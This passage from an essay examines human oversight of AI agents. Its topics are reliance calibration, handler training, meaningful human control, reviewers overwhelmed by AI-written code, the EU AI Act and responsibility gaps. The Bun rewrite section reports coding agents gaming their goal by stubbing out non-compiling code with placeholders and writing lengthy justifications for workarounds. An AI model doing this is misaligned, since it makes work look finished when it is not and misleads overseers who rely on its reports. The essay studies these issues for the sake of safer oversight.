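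A hospital would learn more from comparing how often doctors accept the agent's correct drafts with how often they accept its wrong ones than from surveying their trust in it. A doctor who accepts 98 per cent of both adds nothing by signing, whatever she says in a survey. One who accepts 98 per cent of the correct drafts and 20 per cent of the wrong ones is relying on the agent well, which is roughly what Ferrario and other researchers call appropriate reliance. Everett and colleagues note that explanations don't reliably increase people's trust, but that shouldn't worry a hospital much, because an explanation that made doctors more willing to sign wrong drafts would increase their trust and harm patients.

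The staff who use the Allegheny screening tool show that people can calibrate their reliance fairly well. Kawakami and colleagues studied them in 2022. The tool's score tended to rise as more people reported a family, but the staff knew that parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and they could take this into account. They also doubted the tool because its score sometimes changed when they ran it twice on what seemed to be the same information. Studies of the tool have not found that its users relied on it too much. The staff had information about each family that the tool lacked. A doctor who knows her patients may have a similar advantage over the medication agent, but a doctor who has never met the patient and sees only the records that the agent has already read probably doesn't.

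### Whom the patient can trust

The patient in the hospital bed can't calibrate her reliance on the agent, because she doesn't see the drafts and may not know that the agent exists. She has to depend on the people who use it, and people can be trusted in the full sense. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) similarly argues, in reply to Simion and Kelp, that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs warn against confusing trust in a system with trust in its parts. Someone can trust a prison system without trusting the prisoners, or a hospital without trusting its software.

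Her doctor and her hospital have made commitments to her, so on Hawley's account they can betray her. They might do so even if her treatment contains no errors, for example by telling her that a doctor reviews every order when the doctor has stopped reading them. Rathkopf and Heinrichs suggest that informed consent may need to cover strange errors, though they admit the idea will be hard to explain to patients. The hospital might tell her that the agent makes fewer mistakes than its doctors, but that a few of the agent's mistakes are ones no doctor would make. She may well accept that, particularly if the hospital can also tell her who checks the agent's work.

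## Human supervision

The person who checks the medication agent's work is usually a doctor with patients to see and a couple of hundred drafts to sign. She wasn't chosen for her knowledge of the agent, and she may have spent little or no time learning where it goes wrong. A guide-dog school would not give a dog to someone so unprepared. Wood thinks hospitals and armies should prepare people to work with AI systems much as dog trainers prepare people to work with dogs.

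### Handlers instead of users

Wood is concerned with opaque systems, whose route from input to output nobody can follow. He wants the people who work with opaque AI in medicine and war to be handlers rather than users, like a soldier who works with a combat assault dog. Unlike someone using a hammer, who can assume that it will behave like a hammer, a dog's handler knows that the dog may do something unexpected and is there partly to deal with that.

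Wood argues that trust doesn't require transparency. Suppose nobody understands how a weapon picks its targets, but it has worked in every test and holds its fire whenever the target is unclear. Wood thinks we could reasonably call it capable, reliable and even, a little awkwardly, ethical. After all, we trust other people without seeing into their heads. He is also wary of software that explains a system's outputs, because a wrong explanation may damage trust more than no explanation would. That may be true, but it is useful for a doctor to learn that an agent's explanations are wrong, even if the doctor then trusts it less.

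Wood would rather rely on familiarity. A dog's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why dogs behave as they do. Pilots and tank commanders sometimes feel that something is wrong with their machines before they can say what. Wood thinks that handlers can develop a similar feel for an AI system, and that in combat they may have no time for anything slower. To do so, they should be present while the system is being trained, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break it. After each deployment they should help the technicians find out what went wrong, and they should have a say in any retraining.

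The role also makes the handler responsible for the outcome. A dog handler decides when to take off the muzzle, so he is responsible for what the dog then does. An officer may order an AI handler to carry out a task with the system, but the handler must judge whether using it there would be lawful and stop if it wouldn't. Wood expects this to prevent some of the harm as well as assign responsibility for it, because avoiding harm becomes a particular person's job.

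Familiarity is the weakest part of the argument. Wood concedes in a footnote that an owner's trust may not make her better at predicting her dog, and that prediction also takes some technical knowledge. The handlers who reported alerts at red paper in an empty church knew their dogs well, but their expectations still misled them. Someone who works with an AI system every day may likewise become confident in her predictions faster than she gets better at making them.

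### Why a dog, and where the comparison stops

Other writers have compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Wood thinks the comparison is partly right but rejects it because using child soldiers is such a serious wrong that it distorts the discussion. Frightened children are also very unpredictable, and an army could not lawfully use a weapon anywhere near as erratic.

Military writers increasingly use the centaur, half man and half horse, as a model of a person and a machine working as one. Wood grants that the image has helped people design better teams. But a centaur's horse half can't act on its own, whereas the main worry about AI weapons is that they will do something nobody intended. People also trust a part of themselves differently from a partner. A dog is a better model because it can be reliable, well trained and close to its handler and still disobey.

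Wood concedes that AI systems differ from dogs in several ways. Armies may network their AI systems, so one fault can spread to many weapons at once, and he wants much closer human control than a dog would need. A dog may go wrong because it is afraid or overexcited, while an AI system may go wrong because of a programming error, poor training data, data poisoned by an enemy, or electronic interference.

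A handler can usually see when a dog is frightened, but the medication agent's drafts read just as smoothly when they are wrong. A pharmacist could still learn that the agent tends to make mistakes with patients who have just moved between wards, because their records arrive in two parts. This would be knowledge of risky situations more than a feel for the agent's mood, and she could write it down and teach it.

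Wood also worries about attachment. One soldier, in tears, brought a damaged bomb-disposal robot to a repair shop and asked whether staff could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot, although armies use these robots so that soldiers don't have to take such risks. Wood suggests that handlers train with a particular AI program, which the army then installs in replaceable vehicles, so that losing a vehicle doesn't feel like losing a partner. That solution would not help with a pharmacist who has spent a year defending the medication agent to sceptical colleagues and may be slow to report that it has got worse.

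### Meaningful human control

Wood describes how someone should prepare to supervise a system, but a hospital also needs a way to tell whether anyone controls that system. Diplomats and campaigners had a similar problem with autonomous weapons. Many agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they had no clear account of what that meant.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to say what such control requires. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. They borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone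 with a severe phobia of open spaces may fail the first requirement, because they can see every reason to go outside and help an injured neighbour and still be unable to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and they set two conditions for control.

The first requirement is tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, even when circumstances change. In one well-known case, a program seemed to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies very well, but it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Its score on similar pictures did not reveal that it was tracking the wrong thing.

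The hospital can test the medication agent for tracking by copying a patient's record and changing one fact at a time:

- If the patient were allergic to penicillin, the agent would not draft penicillin.
- If she were not allergic and penicillin were the best choice, the agent would draft it.
- If only the wording of the doctor's request were different, the draft would stay the same.

Given how much wording affected the agents that Libert and colleagues tested, the last of these may be the hardest to pass.

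A system can also track one reason and miss another. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's distinction between proximal reasons, which are close to the action, and distal reasons, which are further from it. Suppose a doctor who has spent a month helping a patient come off opioids asks an agent for something to stop the patient's pain tonight, and the agent drafts a prescription for a strong opioid. It has tracked her proximal reason, to stop the pain, but missed her distal one, to get the patient off opioids. A doctor who checks only whether the agent did what she asked will miss this kind of failure.

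Tracking does not guarantee good behaviour either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They count the weapon as controlled, because it does what the commander wants for the commander's reasons, and the commander is plainly guilty. *Anticipatory Human Oversight* also describes a stricter view, that a system must respond to good reasons and not just to whatever motivates the person in charge. The stricter view is needed to protect the patient whom a manager wants sedated for being noisy.

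The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may justifiably hold that person to account for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements. For example, nobody is in control of a weapon if its programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

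The medication agent comes close to this case. The doctor knows that the family will blame her if a draft she signed kills someone, but she doesn't know where the agent is weak. The developer's engineers know more about that and may assume that a doctor will catch the errors. The hospital could address this by making a pharmacist the agent's handler, letting her test each version and giving her the authority to switch it off. Wood's proposal and this account are therefore fairly compatible. Neither requires anyone to see how the agent computes its answers, but tracing shows that giving someone the title of handler is not enough.

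People can control a system without making a decision at the last moment. Some critics of autonomous weapons want a person to approve each attack shortly before it happens, while others think careful planning can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can come earlier, provided the planner really understands the system. They give the example of a pilot whose collision-avoidance system takes over in split-second emergencies. He should normally defer to it, so his main duty is to check beforehand that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to. Designers have to make that check possible. Likewise, the pharmacist's tests before a new version reaches the ward might give the hospital more control than the doctor's signature does.

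### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

A supervisor can fail in two opposite ways. The better-known is automation bias, which Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* defines as relying too much on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. The paper warns that this can lead to accidents or unintended escalation in military settings.

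But people can also reject good advice. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of a study of military decisions that found strong evidence of aversion to algorithms rather than the automation bias many people fear. The aversion was especially strong when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations, a more favorable result for explanations than Wood's argument would predict. Reluctance to kill bystanders on a machine's advice is not obviously a mistake, though, and whether aversion makes people safer depends on how often the rejected advice was right.

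Both kinds of failure can hurt patients, and it is possible to work out when a supervisor does more good than harm. Let e be the share of the agent's drafts that are wrong, d the share of wrong drafts that the doctor corrects, and f the share of correct drafts that she changes into wrong ones. If all errors are equally harmful, she prevents more harm than she causes when

e × d > (1 − e) × f.

Suppose a clinician reviews an AI agent's drafts, 0.5 per cent of which are wrong, and corrects 80 per cent of the wrong ones. If she also spoils more than about one in 250 of the correct drafts, her patients would be better off if she signed everything unread. With an agent that makes a tenth as many errors, the limit falls to one in 2,500. As agents improve, a person therefore finds it harder to make them safer by correcting individual drafts, even if she is as competent as ever.

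### When the work doubles

The best recent evidence of how supervisors behave under pressure comes from software companies, which record every change to their code. Developers submit each change as a "pull request", and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the product.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as written by AI. The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times,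 so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

The company coped mostly by handing review to software:

| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| a review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |

Throughout the period, reviewers approved about half of all changes without comment. The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total number of changes tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes increased roughly ninefold.

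None of this did obvious harm. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had added little safety. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The results therefore rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but quality could still be declining slowly.

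They also can't be sure how much of the extra output AI caused, since developers chose when to start using it. Their more cautious estimate is that AI increased output by 46 per cent rather than doubling it. This uncertainty matters less for supervision, because the reviewers had twice as much to read whatever the cause.

The reviewers don't seem to be less careful with AI-written code than with other code. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to approval. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-generated changes get no review, and that people involved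 in the rest are often steering the agent instead of checking its code independently. People seem to be reading a smaller share of the code, though they check what they read carefully.

Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and this rate hardly changed after agents arrived. For "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automated work, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so automation doesn't explain the whole gap.

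More worryingly for Wood, the people who know a project least may get the least scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5 per cent of the changes people made with AI came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Reviewers approved these contributors' changes faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, the reverse of what happened with changes people made alone. Most of the changes made with AI closed without any explicit review.

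Reviewers have started using AI to manage their workload. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent used it to understand changes or guide their review, and 25 per cent used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. The survey gave no evidence that this solves the problem of volume. A hospital that used a second AI system to choose which drafts the doctor should read could direct her time better, but she would depend on that system to recognise a dangerous draft.

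### One engineer and sixty-four agents

Sometimes AI systems produce so much work that a supervisor can't read even a meaningful sample of it. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, and wrote it in the language Zig. In May 2026 he had AI agents translate the whole program into another language, Rust, because he was tired of crashes and memory leaks, many of which Rust's compiler would have caught. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says the work took 11 days, used about 50 automated workflows and up to 64 agents at a time, and added just over a million lines. Reading one line every two seconds without sleeping would have taken him 23 days.

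He supervised the process that produced the code instead:

1. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model. AI reviewers then looked for faults in the rules, and he read them himself.
2. He tried the process on 3 files before running it on all 1,448.
3. One agent wrote each piece of code. At least two others, which saw the code but not the first agent's reasoning, had instructions to find reasons why it was wrong, and another made the corrections.
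4. He ran Bun's existing tests, which make over a million separate checks, and confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.
5. When something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

Two minutes into the first full run, agents were issuing commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work. Later, agents told to get the code to compile replaced the parts that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. Some tests could overwhelm the computer and, in his words, "needed stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system limit their memory and processing power. The machine still crashed several times.

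Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the new version of Bun since June, and Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version not yet on general release. This supports the claim that Anthropic shipped the new version, but it doesn't test its quality. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who was using one of its unreleased models, so he has an interest in the result.

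It is still a good example of one person supervising a large amount of AI work, though it only partly fits Wood's model. Sumner can't have known the new model very well, but he knew Bun better than anyone. He also had a working program to copy and a huge set of tests that didn't depend on the agents' opinion of their work. He needed those tests because the reviewing agents ran on the same model as the writing agents and could have missed the same mistakes. He could let the code fail thousands of times before anybody used it. A hospital can build tests from old cases, but it has no comparable set of tests for the right treatment of a new patient, and it can't give her the wrong drug several times while someone improves the instructions.

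### Getting to know something that keeps changing

Wood's handler needs time with the system, and developers may not allow much. During the study by He and colleagues, Anthropic released three major models, in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. The company also abandoned one of its two AI coding tools that February.

Rare errors make this harder. Suppose the agent makes a certain strange mistake once in 10,000 drafts, and a doctor signs 200 drafts a day. In six months, or about 120 working days, she will sign about 24,000 drafts and have two or three chances to notice the mistake. By the time she suspects a pattern, the hospital may have replaced the model.

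Some kind of experience seems to carry over when the models change. At the software company, developers' output was about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months of using AI and twice that level after nine, even though the models changed in the meantime. He and colleagues can't separate the effect of practice from that of better models. Either way, the gain was in how much work developers could get out of AI. People commented on a shrinking share of the results during the same period, so the study offers no evidence that anyone was getting better at noticing errors.

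A hospital can preserve some of what its handler learns if she writes it down. The pharmacist could keep a file of every case the agent got wrong, run each new version on all of them, and have the new version draft alongside the old one for a few weeks without anyone acting on its drafts. This would catch old faults that return. Someone would still have to look for new ones, like the lapses in honesty that made OpenAI hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and that is a good reason to adopt Wood's advice that handlers should try to break their systems. The hospital could also refuse to change models until she has finished testing, if the developer will keep the old one running.

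### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The people who do it must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

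- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

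These duties do not apply yet. The first were due to take effect in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk rules. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and certain work for courts, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The later date probably applies to the medication agent. The Act exempts military systems, so it does not cover the cases that concern Wood most.

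Article 14 requires much of what the tracing condition requires, since the supervisor has to understand the system and be able to stop it. But it sets no minimum for the errors she must catch and no limit on the drafts she may have to check in an hour. Telling her about automation bias is also easier than preventing it. A regulator could argue that a doctor with 200 drafts to check and a stop button isn't overseeing the system "effectively", but the hospital could offer a training certificate and a screenshot as evidence that it had met every requirement on the list.

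### When a signature makes a difference

If checking a draft properly takes two minutes, checking 200 takes six hours and forty minutes. A doctor who also has a ward to run can't do that, however well trained she is. If she signs a bad draft and the patient dies, the hospital will know who approved the order, but her signature will have done almost nothing to prevent the death. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible when they lack real control can be unfair, and that courts may find it difficult to do. They insist that tracing is not just a way to find a culprit after an accident, because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent one.

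The hospital can test whether its doctors are in that position. Airports test the staff who screen luggage by adding images of weapons to some X-ray scans. A hospital could insert drafts with known errors, have the pharmacy block any that a doctor signs, and count how many she catches. It should also include correct drafts that look odd, to see how many of those she spoils. If she catches most of the errors and spoils very few good drafts, her supervision is protecting patients. If she signs nearly everything, the hospital should give her fewer drafts or more information, or have her write down her own choice of drug before she sees the agent's.

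It could also decide that she shouldn't sign routine orders at all. A pharmacist with time to test the agent, authority to suspend it and regular reports on how patients fared might prevent more harm than fifty hurried doctors, even without seeing most of the orders. The doctors could then check only the orders for unusual patients.

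## Who is responsible when the system cannot be

Suppose the hospital has doctors check only the orders for unusual patients. One night the medication agent orders penicillin for a woman who is allergic to it, and she dies. The agent had disregarded the allergy because a letter from her previous clinic described it in an odd way. The pharmacist had tested the agent for weeks, the developer had tested it for months, and no doctor was supposed to read such a routine order. When the woman's husband asks whose fault it was, the hospital may not have an answer.

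### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised this problem in 2004. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, explain that he was concerned with machines that work without close supervision and also learn, so that nobody can fully predict them. A mechanical loom works by itself too, but it does the same thing every time. If it crushes someone's hand, there is usually a person who should have foreseen the danger. A learning machine can surprise everyone even when it is working normally, and this may be the price of its better performance overall. Matthias's argument is roughly this:

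1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she had some control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Learning machines sometimes cause harms that nobody could have controlled or foreseen.
3. The machines themselves cannot be morally responsible.
4. So nobody is morally responsible for some of the harms that learning machines cause.

Matthias thought that this result offended our sense of justice and put trust in society at risk. In 2007, Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons and concluded that armies could not use them ethically.

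"Responsible" can mean several things. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, cites a list by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci that separates culpability, or deserving blame, from accountability, which involves explaining oneself to others. Premise 1 is most plausible for culpability. The pharmacist doesn't deserve blame for an error she could not have foreseen, but she or her employer may still owe the husband an explanation. The hospital could therefore have a gap in culpability and still pass the third part of the test for safe embedding, which requires only that some person or organisation answers for the harm.

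Few people deny premise 3, that machines cannot be responsible. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, Christian List is an exception and has suggested that AI systems might bear responsibility as organisations do. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that the comparison fails. A company that poisons a river can be responsible because it makes its choices through human members. A machine acts on beliefs and desires that its designers settled in advance, so it is more like someone who has been secretly manipulated, and we excuse such people. Courtenage concedes that a machine with a loose enough design might be free enough to be responsible. Developers tune a language model on a huge number of judgements about how it should behave, which strengthens the comparison with manipulation, even though the model's design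 may look loose because nobody wrote its dispositions line by line.

### Partners, instruments and animals

Critics more often deny premise 2. They argue that whoever chooses an unpredictable machine is responsible for the results. Nobody foresaw that the agent would give this woman penicillin, but the hospital knew the agent would make some mistakes and used it anyway. The usual reply is that refusing to use such machines would be a bad policy once they are safer than the alternative. If the agent kills five patients a year and doctors doing the same work killed twenty, it is hard to see what the hospital did wrong.

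Sven Nyholm has a different reason for denying premise 2. He argues that present AI systems do not act alone. They pursue goals under the supervision of someone who can stop them or take over, which Nyholm regards as a kind of collaboration. He imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery was the adult's idea, but the child carries the gun and does most of the work while the adult watches, ready to step in if necessary. The adult is plainly responsible, though he does very little. Nyholm thinks someone who supervises a self-driving car is in a similar position, as is a company that monitors its cars and keeps updating them to drive as it prefers.

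The example shows why it is no excuse that the machine did most of the work. It is less useful for the penicillin case, because the adult wanted the robbery to happen, whereas nobody wanted the agent to ignore an allergy. The adult was also watching only one child and could have stepped in, while a doctor who has 200 drafts to sign, or instructions not to read the routine ones, could not have.

The philosopher Sebastian Köhler accepts Nyholm's description of AI systems as supervised agents but denies that they collaborate with anyone. People who do something together share an intention, as two friends do when they go for a walk, unlike two strangers walking side by side. On Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, each must intend that the two of them do it, and both must know this. A passenger can intend just to use a self-driving car to get home, and the car can do its job without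 intending anything about the two of them. Margaret Gilbert's account would exclude all machines, because she thinks people who act together take on obligations to each other, which only moral agents can have.

Köhler would treat an AI system as an instrument that happens to be an agent, like a police dog. We already have rules for such instruments. Someone who sells an attack dog must train it well enough for the job, make sure its user can control it, and warn the user of the risks. The user must keep it from hurting bystanders and not use it where the danger is too great. Whoever breaks these rules is responsible for the harm that follows. Köhler argues that if a bystander has a 5 per cent chance of injury, it doesn't matter whether the danger comes from a dog or from a machine that behaves randomly. He would make the rules for AI stricter, because designers have more control over a machine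 than breeders have over a dog.

Köhler's account deals with most of the supposed responsibility gap. If nobody can predict what an armed robot will do, using it is reckless, whereas an unpredictable chess program can't hurt anybody. In the few remaining cases, a reliable system occasionally does harm although everyone took proper care. Köhler calls these accidents and agrees with Matthias that nobody is responsible for them, but he thinks this is how it should be.

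The husband may find this hard to accept, because a nurse who gave his wife penicillin without reading the allergy list would have been negligent, but now that a machine reads the list, the same mistake is an accident. By using the agent, the hospital has replaced deaths that were often somebody's fault with a smaller number that are nobody's fault. This is probably much of why people feel there is a gap, and they can feel it even if the hospital was right to use the agent.

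Müller replies that people should assign someone to answer for each AI agent. She calls people "paternalistically responsible" for AI agents, as owners are for animals. People decide what the agent may do, so they answer for what it does. When a dog bites the postman, we hold the owner responsible to a reasonable extent, and we don't always ask whether he foresaw the bite. On this reading, Müller denies premise 1, because responsibility can come from a role as well as from control and foresight.

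Müller's proposal closes the gap in accountability but not the gap in culpability, since a dog's owner can answer for a bite without being to blame for it. Gogoshin describes several similar proposals. Maximilian Kiener thinks that people involved in making or using an AI system can take responsibility for a harm even if they are not to blame for it, by apologising, asking how the victims are and making sure it doesn't happen again. Champagne and Tonkens would have a high-ranking officer accept responsibility in advance for everything a military robot does. Their version does more for safety, because the officer has a reason to scrutinise the robot before anyone switches it on. The danger is that the army will appoint an officer mainly so that someone can resign if the robot does harm.

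Some responsibility gaps may not need filling. Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, proposes filling a gap only if several conditions hold, including that the harm is more than trivial, that addressing it achieves some good connected with responsibility, and that nothing else would achieve that good. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If the hospital could prevent, correct and make up for the agent's mistakes without holding anyone responsible, it could leave the gap unfilled.

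### What blame does for safety

Gogoshin thinks we could do most of this without blame. Gogoshin accepts that responsibility gaps arise where people use AI, but denies that they are unique to AI or that AI itself causes them. On this view, our practices of praising and blaming people were already badly flawed, and their worthwhile benefits do not depend on whether a machine can be responsible. So Gogoshin rejects Matthias's claim that the gap is a serious threat, but does not dispute his premises. Whether Gogoshin is right depends on what people get from holding one another responsible.

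One benefit is deterrence. Daniel Dennett points out that most people are rational enough to avoid punishment, so the threat of it reduces wrongdoing. A nurse who could lose her licence has an extra reason to read the allergy list, but the agent has no licence. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) grant in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that engineers can easily design an AI system to respond to penalties. Engineers can just as easily make it stop responding or delete its memory of past penalties, so penalties are not a reliable deterrent for the system. The threat has to target the developer and the hospital, which can lose money and customers, and their managers, who can lose their jobs.

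Holding people responsible can also improve them, and this function of blame is the one least weakened when the participant is a machine. According to the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, we become more sensitive to moral reasons partly through other people's resentment and gratitude. The agent can't learn this way, but it doesn't need to, because the developer can retrain it and send the correction to every hospital.

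Correction may even work better without blame. Gogoshin takes two examples from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota's early factories punished workers for mistakes, so workers hid them, small problems grew, and the company became notorious for poor cars. It later treated every reported fault as useful information about the system, and its quality improved enormously. Air traffic controllers made far fewer errors after a similar change. Waller opposes blame and chose success stories, and Toyota began to take its workers' suggestions seriously at the same time, so it isn't clear how much the absence of blame contributed. Still, the examples suggest that a doctor who expects punishment for every bad draft she signs will keep quiet about the ones nobody else noticed.

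After a harm, someone also has to repair what can be repaired. The hospital can pay the husband, explain what happened and change its procedures. It can apologise too, and the apology can be sincere even if the person making it did nothing wrong, just as a dog's owner can be sorry that the dog bit the postman. David Enoch argues that people have a duty to take responsibility for some things at the edge of their agency. An apology generated by the medication agent would achieve much less, because it may be an apology only in form.

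Recognising the victim is harder. On some accounts, to blame someone is to protest against what their conduct implied, for instance that the victim didn't matter. Miranda Fricker adds that blame aims at remorse, in which the wrongdoer painfully sees what they did. The agent had no attitude towards the woman, so the husband can protest only against people, and perhaps none of them treated her life as unimportant. He may still need someone to acknowledge that she was a person and that the hospital's system killed her. Vallor and Vierkant imagine a self-driving vehicle that ploughs through a camp of homeless people to avoid a traffic jam. They think fining the company would not satisfy the victims or restore trust if no particular person was blamed.

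Gogoshin replies that victims of human wrongdoers often don't get this satisfaction either. Remorse, unlike an apology, can't be demanded. Blame often makes people defensive or teaches them to avoid blame instead of harm, and it can trap those who lack the means to make amends. All of this may be true, but AI could still make things worse. If only half of victims now receive a proper acknowledgement, a drop to a quarter would still be a loss.

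Gogoshin argues that before anyone uses an AI system, the people with a legitimate stake in it should know what it does, how often it fails and how badly, and should agree that its role is necessary and serves the public. They then share responsibility for the decision to use it and treat mistakes as chances to improve. This is good advice for the hospital, but it assumes that the range of errors is largely knowable in advance. Strange errors and models that can recognise a test both make that less likely, and the husband will still want to talk to someone when the forecast of errors is wrong.

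### Vulnerability to others

Vallor and Vierkant also call knowledge and control "red herrings" in this debate, because people often lack both. Experiments suggest that hunger, hidden stereotypes and other influences affect our decisions without our noticing. When someone asks for our reasons, we may invent them, as language models do when asked to explain their mistakes. Psychologists dispute how reliable and important many of these findings are. But if even some of them hold, a strict reading of premise 1 would excuse people for many things we rightly hold them responsible for.

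Vallor and Vierkant prefer to justify holding someone responsible by the effects on their future conduct, as Vargas and McGeer do. Suppose a nurse takes some patients' pain less seriously than others' because of a bias she doesn't know about and can't control. If a patient confronts her, she may learn to notice it. On this view, it is fair to hold her responsible if doing so helps her become a more responsible person. In principle, we could develop similar practices for AI systems, understood to include the people who build and run them, and demand that they do better.

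These practices work between people who are vulnerable to each other. The patient's anger hurts the nurse, and her reply can comfort him or make things worse. But the agent has no feelings for his anger to affect. Vallor and Vierkant consider this the smaller part of the problem, since many people around the agent do have feelings. But those people are spread across several organisations, and few have roles that require them to face the people the agent harms. The engineer who tuned the model, for example, will probably never hear the dead woman's name. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap.

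This explains better than Matthias's argument why the husband might feel cheated by a hospital that has followed every procedure. But the problem may not be peculiar to AI. Engineers who design infusion pumps rarely meet patients either, and pumps are still fairly safe because manufacturers face recalls and lawsuits. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed AI gap is a case of older problems, such as the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that none of them seems responsible for it. Unlike the pump, though, the agent takes over some of the doctor's judgement, so a vulnerable person makes fewer of the decisions.

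A hospital could reduce the vulnerability gap at little expense by having the pharmacist who acts as the agent's handler meet the families of patients the agent harms. Its contract with the developer could require someone with the power to change the model to attend too. These meetings might help future patients more than adding another page to the test report would.

### How blaming a machine hides people

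The problem so far has been that nobody seems to be responsible. It is worse if people blame the machine. Schmitz and Bryson call this an "ethics sink", a responsibility gap that people fail to see because they have wrongly treated something as a moral agent.

The danger is greatest in government offices, because officials there already pass responsibility along. In the sociologist Max Weber's ideal bureaucracy, a civil servant carries out lawful orders even if she disagrees with them. In exchange, she bears little blame for the results, because responsibility passes up the hierarchy to politicians whom voters can remove. This works only if every step leads to another person. If officials treat an AI system as one of the decision-makers, responsibility can stop at the system instead of reaching a person.

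Suppose a disability benefits office uses an AI system to assess claims, and the system wrongly stops a woman's payments. The clerk tells her that the system made the decision. After complaints in the newspapers, the minister announces that the office has suspended the system and will replace it. Nobody asks who bought a system that couldn't understand her doctor's letters, or who told the clerks not to overrule it, yet it looks as if somebody has been punished for the mistake.

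Schmitz and Bryson describe two mistakes that can produce an ethics sink. One is to confuse switching a system off with punishing it. Floridi and Sanders, who held that machines could be accountable without being responsible, proposed censuring a misbehaving program by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. These are sensible safety measures, but Schmitz and Bryson think calling them accountability makes no more sense than saying we hold a fly responsible when we swat it. The other mistake is to judge a machine's moral standing by how it seems to the people who use it. Companies can make their products seem as human as they like, so their spending on advertising could affect who gets blamed.

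They insist that ethics sinks are not inevitable. Someone designs the system and the office around it, and Schmitz and Bryson want people to regard a design that lets responsibility disappear as plainly negligent. They propose three rules:

1. Keep clear and fair lines of accountability that lead to human beings.
2. Make sure that people can verify that the system is working correctly.
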